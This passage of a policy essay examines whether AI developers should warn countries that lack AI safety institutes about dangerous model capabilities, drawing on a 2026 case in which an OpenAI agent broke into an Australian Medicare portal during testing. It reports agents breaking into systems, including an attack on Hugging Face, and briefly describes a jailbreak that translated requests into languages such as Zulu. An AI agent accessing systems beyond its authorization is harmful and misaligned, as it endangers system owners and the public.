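Where a country has no safety institute, a developer can reasonably say that it has no institute to brief or give model access to. Nobody should give a model that can break into power grids to a ministry that can't run it securely. But a family in Kampala is in danger whether or not its government has hired an AI expert. If Goodin is right that the general duty to protect people returns to everyone when nobody has a special duty to protect them, the developer has more to do where there is no institute.

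American courts have faced a similar problem with lawsuits. In the 1940s a New York bank asked a court to approve its management of a trust fund and notified the fund's many beneficiaries only through a newspaper. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), the Supreme Court held that this notice was enough for beneficiaries the bank couldn't reasonably trace, but not for those whose addresses it had, because it could have written to them.

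The case suggests that a duty to warn still applies when some recipients are hard to find. The developer should write directly to every government that has a suitable contact and publish a general warning for everyone else. The case doesn't show that anyone owes Ugandans a warning in the first place, since the beneficiaries already had a legal claim on the fund.

The lack of a safety institute also makes publication more urgent. If the company in the pathogen case briefs a competent institute and waits a month before publishing, the institute can spend that month checking the finding and preparing hospitals. In Uganda, no one would be working on the problem during that month. The countries that are hardest to brief therefore have the strongest claim to early publication of general risk information. That claim does not extend to operational detail, which would be as dangerous in Uganda as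 anywhere else.

### How OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach

A 2026 breach in Australia shows what can happen to a developer's cross-border warning even when the receiving country has a safety institute. It is one of the few cases in which the public can follow events almost hour by hour after the warning arrived. The breach was not a catastrophe, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's health records had been exposed.

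On 18 June, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. The agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending during internal testing. Information Age, the magazine of Australia's professional body for computing, reconstructed the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

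OpenAI found the breach only later, while reviewing old test and training runs after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Australian time, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email explained how the agent had got in and offered a briefing.

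Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend, on 15 September, they confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. They took the portal offline that evening. The responsible minister's advisers heard on 17 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

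That was 92 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, or at least had no record of it. It then waited at least 29 more days before writing. The other nine days passed inside the Australian government. Most of the delay was therefore OpenAI's, but sending the email to a public inbox added to the delay within the Australian government.

OpenAI could have warned a more senior official. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received the email. Altman may not have known about the breach then, but the meeting shows that the company had contacts at the top of the Australian government when its staff wrote to the tips address.

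The safety institute played almost no part. On 19 September someone in the minister's office texted Services Australia to ask whether it had involved the institute. The agency's security chief replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw. This was sensible, since a break-in is a job for cybersecurity staff, but a finding about pathogens sent to the same inbox would have reached people with no training to judge it.

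People who rely on their own government to warn them may wait as long as they would for a warning from a foreign company. Services Australia, a government agency, took 50 days or more to report 117 of the 165 personal data breaches it had to disclose to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

### What the Australian public heard, and when

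On 18 September, after OpenAI disclosed several other incidents overseas, staff in the minister's office worried that the company would announce this one before the government was ready. The security chief wrote that he would "seek agreement" from OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". The message doesn't show whether OpenAI agreed.

He had some reason to ask. His team was still checking the logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI reported, and a few days without publicity can help with that. But the portal had been offline for three days, so an announcement would have given attackers little to use. He was probably also trying to avoid embarrassment, since an internal briefing from the same day rated the incident low in impact and highlighted the media coverage such stories were getting.

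Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public a few days later, about two weeks after the email and three months after the breach. A foreign government can ask a developer to stay quiet, so a warning given to the government may not reach its people. Australians found out about the request only because a senator demanded the documents. A journalist in Eritrea who suspected a similar request would have no parliament that could demand them.

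OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He explained the company's conduct by saying that its staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that they had treated the breach as a technical matter for technical people. Information Age reports that he also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

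That last admission is relevant to the pathogen case, where only the company knows about the danger and its wish to be certain before speaking can keep everyone else ignorant for weeks. Kwon said that OpenAI had learned it was better to tell people early, even with incomplete information, and that it would now notify the affected party at once and then investigate with them.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's practice changed. The company told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC, Kenya's state broadcaster. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, but these were organisations the agents had affected. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model before anyone has used it has no victim to notify, and Kwon's new practice doesn't clearly cover that case.

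At the same hearing, an Anthropic executive said that his company would report such an incident to Australian authorities within days. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, as the Czech public broadcaster ČT24 reported in *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would make reporting compulsory. His government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach, including a deadline for reporting harm caused by AI and a new regulator that can test models and impose heavy fines. The government has not yet set the deadline, but companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties. Albanese wants to put the AI law before parliament in 2027. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had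 argued that reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report met none of these requirements (The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*).

The reporting duty would apply to cyber incidents and to AI systems that behave in ways their developers did not intend. A model that answers a biologist's questions accurately may be doing what its developer trained it to do, so Australia might not be told about the finding in the pathogen case unless the law also covers dangerous test results.

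### Other bodies that could receive a warning

A country without an AI safety institute usually has other officials whose job is to receive warnings from abroad. Some international bodies could also spread a warning, although they were not designed for this.

| Channel | Who receives the warning | How fast | Who may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber response teams | Technical staff in roughly 140 countries | Hours or days, if someone reads the message | Countries without a team, health officials and the public |
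| Contact points under the International Health Regulations | Health officials in nearly every country | Potentially a day or two, once the World Health Organization decides to act | Cybersecurity staff and, at first, the public |
| UN scientific panel on AI | All UN members and anyone who reads its reports | Months | People who need to know about an unpublished finding |
| International AI Safety Report | Anyone who can read it online | Up to a year | The same people |
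| Security Council briefing | Fifteen governments, and the public if the meeting is open | A day, once the Council agrees to meet | Governments and people not following the meeting |
| Publication in several languages | Anyone online, and people they tell | Immediately | People offline or without a translation |

National cyber response teams, including Uganda's, already handle warnings about software flaws, and many know each other through international associations. If a model can attack banks or power grids, such a team is a better recipient than a small safety institute, because its staff can tell operators what to repair. But it would be of little use for a warning about a pathogen, and a message can wait in an inbox even in a rich country, as the Australian email did.

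The International Health Regulations are more promising for biological dangers. Countries rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. Each of the 196 parties must have a national contact point that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak that might become an international emergency. The WHO then tells other countries' contact points, in confidence, what those countries need to know.

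A company has no formal role in this system, but the regulations allow the WHO to consider reports from sources other than governments. The company in the pathogen case could therefore write to the WHO. The WHO would normally ask the American government to verify the report before spreading it, but the United States left the organisation in January 2026 and may not cooperate. It is also unclear whether the regulations apply, because they define an event as a case of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. A thief's copy of the model might qualify, but a test result on the company's own servers probably would not.

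Still, nothing prevents the company and the WHO from using the contact points voluntarily. A developer that can't find an AI expert in Kampala could get a message to a Ugandan health official who is on call. That official probably couldn't evaluate the model, but would know how to respond to an unusual cluster of pneumonia.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its forty members come from all regions and serve as individuals. They assess published research and report to all member states, so Uganda receives their conclusions on the same terms as the United States. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advice from experts nominated by about thirty countries, does similar work. Both can help a health ministry understand why AI might help someone make a pathogen, but they review evidence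 that is already available and are too slow for an urgent warning.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported, in the same week that Australians learned of the Medicare breach. This shows that developers can address foreign governments when they want to. But Uganda was not among the Council's fifteen members, and the United States and China, which each have a veto, have the most developers to protect. A general briefing on the dangers of AI is also very different from notice of a particular finding.

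Twenty-two leaders, including those of Kenya and South Africa, called on 21 September for countries to share reports of serious AI incidents and to consider a new institution under the UN, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also wanted every region to have access to trusted experts who can test models. The United States and China, which have the most to report, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France.

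The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) says that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global" and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is hard to reconcile with a network of safety institutes that excludes 158 countries.

Publication is the only channel that does not need an official to receive the warning. It works best when the developer also sends the same text to health ministries, response teams and news agencies, since few people check an AI company's website. About a quarter of the world's people are offline, and in Africa most are. People who are offline would depend on radio stations and neighbours, which is how many of them already hear about epidemics.

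### What writers from Africa, Asia and Latin America ask for

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest African argument on this subject. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety governance. He and his colleagues think advanced AI will do particular damage in countries with weak institutions, recurring armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. They also discuss AI-assisted bioweapons and systems that escape human control, and call mass deaths in poorer countries "particularly unjust" when richer countries built the technology and receive most of its benefits.

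Abungu and colleagues are pessimistic about what those countries can do on their own. A government that blocks a dangerous model can expect people to use a virtual private network to get around the block. The data centre running the model may be in another country, where the government can't easily shut it down. When they wrote, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society, and they expected little change because expertise and money were scarce and other priorities were "endless".

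They want countries to act while companies are still developing the technology. They recommend expert study groups focused on the most advanced AI, national policies that address its dangers, and coalitions that press companies and Western governments to consider its effects elsewhere. They don't ask for a system of warnings, but each of these steps would work better with one. A study group in Kampala, for example, can't advise ministers about an ability that a Californian company has discovered but not disclosed.

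Developers have reason to be careful about which governments they brief, because those with a history of repression may use AI to watch and silence critics. If a developer confides that its model can break into phones, such a government may see a tool it could use as well as a danger. A public warning at least lets the government's critics protect themselves.

Other writers have focused on building institutes. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) compared countries' approaches and examined whether India needed its own institute. India announced one seven months later, with a plan to reflect the country's languages and social diversity. Language could also affect warnings, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got harmful answers from GPT-4 by translating requests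 into languages such as Zulu. A developer that tests only in English may therefore underestimate the danger in South Africa, where many people speak Zulu.

In Brazil, the think tank CEBRI has discussed an institute for "Safety and Opportunities". The name fits Tech Policy Press's expectation that new institutes in developing countries will give more attention to innovation and the benefits of AI. That is a reasonable choice for a country that worries more about missing out on AI than about the risks of AI developed abroad. But such an institute might be a poor recipient for a warning if most of its staff are there to help local companies use products from the developer that sends it.

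A country doesn't need a safety institute to receive warnings. Australia has budgeted about A$30 million for four years of its institute, and few poor countries would spend that much on an institute before funding clinics. A contact point needs a phone that someone always answers and a list of whom to call next. Uganda could give the job to an official who already handles outbreaks or cyberattacks, and regional bodies could share experts to help that official assess a warning.

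### Whether a warning helps a country that can't act on it

Someone could accept all this and still doubt that a warning would help. If Uganda can't test the model, block it or make the company stop, a warning may only worry the family in Kampala. The health ministry might even move money from malaria, which kills thousands of Ugandans every year, to prepare for an epidemic that never comes.

Abungu and colleagues' account of weak regulators seems to support the concern that some countries could not control an AI company after receiving a warning. But a country can act on a warning in at least four other ways.

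Where there is no safety institute, a warning can go to the organisation that runs the affected system, which can repair or disconnect it. Services Australia needed five days and the help of its own security testers to confirm a flaw in its portal, but it could then protect the portal by switching it off. A Ugandan hospital warned that its appointment system is open to attack can also disconnect it, even if nobody there understands the AI model that found the flaw. If the warning doesn't name a system, the hospital can do little more than make backups and install updates.

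A country with no AI safety institute can still use a warning to prepare its people. It may know far more about stopping an epidemic than the company whose model could help start one. In September 2022, Uganda had an outbreak of an Ebola virus for which there was no approved vaccine. Health workers traced and isolated contacts, the government restricted travel in two districts, and the outbreak was over in less than four months. If such a country were warned, its laboratories would know to be more suspicious of unusual samples.

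A ministry that knows about the danger can bargain for help, either by asking the company for diagnostic tests or by asking the WHO for supplies before other countries want them. During the Covid pandemic, the countries that ordered vaccines late waited longest, so an early warning is useful even to a government with little money.

Uganda can also protest. Its diplomats can raise the matter at the UN General Assembly, where their vote counts the same as America's, and its activists can contact groups in California whose members can vote there. Abungu and colleagues recommend that researchers and campaigners in poorer countries persuade their Western counterparts to press their own governments to question the companies. This approach is slow, often fails, and can't begin until somebody knows what to protest about.

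False or exaggerated warnings could lead a health ministry to divert money from malaria, and the same problem arises in the United States. The developer can best address it by stating how likely the danger is and what the ministry could usefully do at that stage, which may be very little. If the advice is to spend nothing yet, the ministry can follow it. A developer in California is poorly placed to decide for the ministry that it would waste the information.

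Another argument for warning countries without a safety institute is reciprocity. The health regulations oblige Uganda to report a dangerous outbreak within a day, partly so that people in Ohio can prepare. Reporting can harm the country that does it. After scientists in southern Africa announced the Omicron variant of Covid in November 2021, the United States, Britain and the EU restricted travel from the region within days. If Uganda has to warn Americans despite that risk, it is hard to see why an American company should be free to withhold a warning because Ugandans might not make good use of it.

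### Why some countries can demand disclosure and others cannot

Australia got an in-person apology, a change of practice and support for a reporting law within a month of its email becoming news. It has only about 27 million people, but OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted decisions from its government. When the story broke, both had partnerships in data centres that would be among the country's largest and still needed government approval, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Both also wanted Australia to change its copyright law so they could train models on local books and music.

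A country with a large or rich market has a simpler source of leverage. Suppose that complying with a country's disclosure law costs a developer $3 million a year in staff, lawyers and legal risk. A developer that earns $400 million a year there will comply, but one that earns $1 million can save money by withdrawing its product. The government would then lose access to the product without getting the warning, and people there could still die in an epidemic caused by the model.

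A country's leverage over a developer depends on what the developer wants from it, while the danger it faces depends on things such as how many hospital beds it has. A country in greater danger can therefore have less leverage. Uganda, for example, is probably more exposed to an epidemic than Australia and much less able to get a developer in California to answer questions about that risk.

Even countries with some leverage have to consider the developer's home government. The Trump administration has objected to Australia's restrictions on social media and said its plans to make platforms responsible for users' safety amount to censorship. Australia went ahead with its AI plans anyway, but a country that relies on American aid or trade preferences might not dare to. The EU has 450 million people and binding duties for developers, but The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights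 an AI Safety Institute* describes EU members as dependent on American and Chinese companies with close ties to their home governments. That dependence can mean losing access to a model, as ENISA did with Mythos.

Countries also have to make concessions to gain leverage over developers. Australia's cybersecurity agencies have urged the government to let frontier developers train models in the country, so that it gains "access and influence". Musicians and publishers fear that they would lose copyright protection as a result. A poorer country might be asked for cheap electricity, land or its citizens' data, and get less in return.

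Small countries have more leverage when they act together. In the example above, fifteen countries worth $1 million each to the developer could adopt the same law and accept a single report. Complying would still cost the developer roughly $3 million, but withdrawing from all fifteen would cost it $15 million. The EU already works this way for Malta, which has about half a million people and would have little hope of questioning an American developer on its own. The African Union's 55 members together have around 1.5 billion people, but they buy far less AI than Europeans do and would first have to agree on a rule.

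A country with no leverage over a developer can also benefit from another country's leverage. Once a developer has written a report for Australia, sending a copy to Uganda takes little extra work. If Australia's 2027 law makes companies publish the general findings, a bank in Kampala that runs the same software can read them on the same day as a bank in Sydney. If the reports go only to the new regulator, Ugandans won't hear about the danger until Australian officials decide to tell them.
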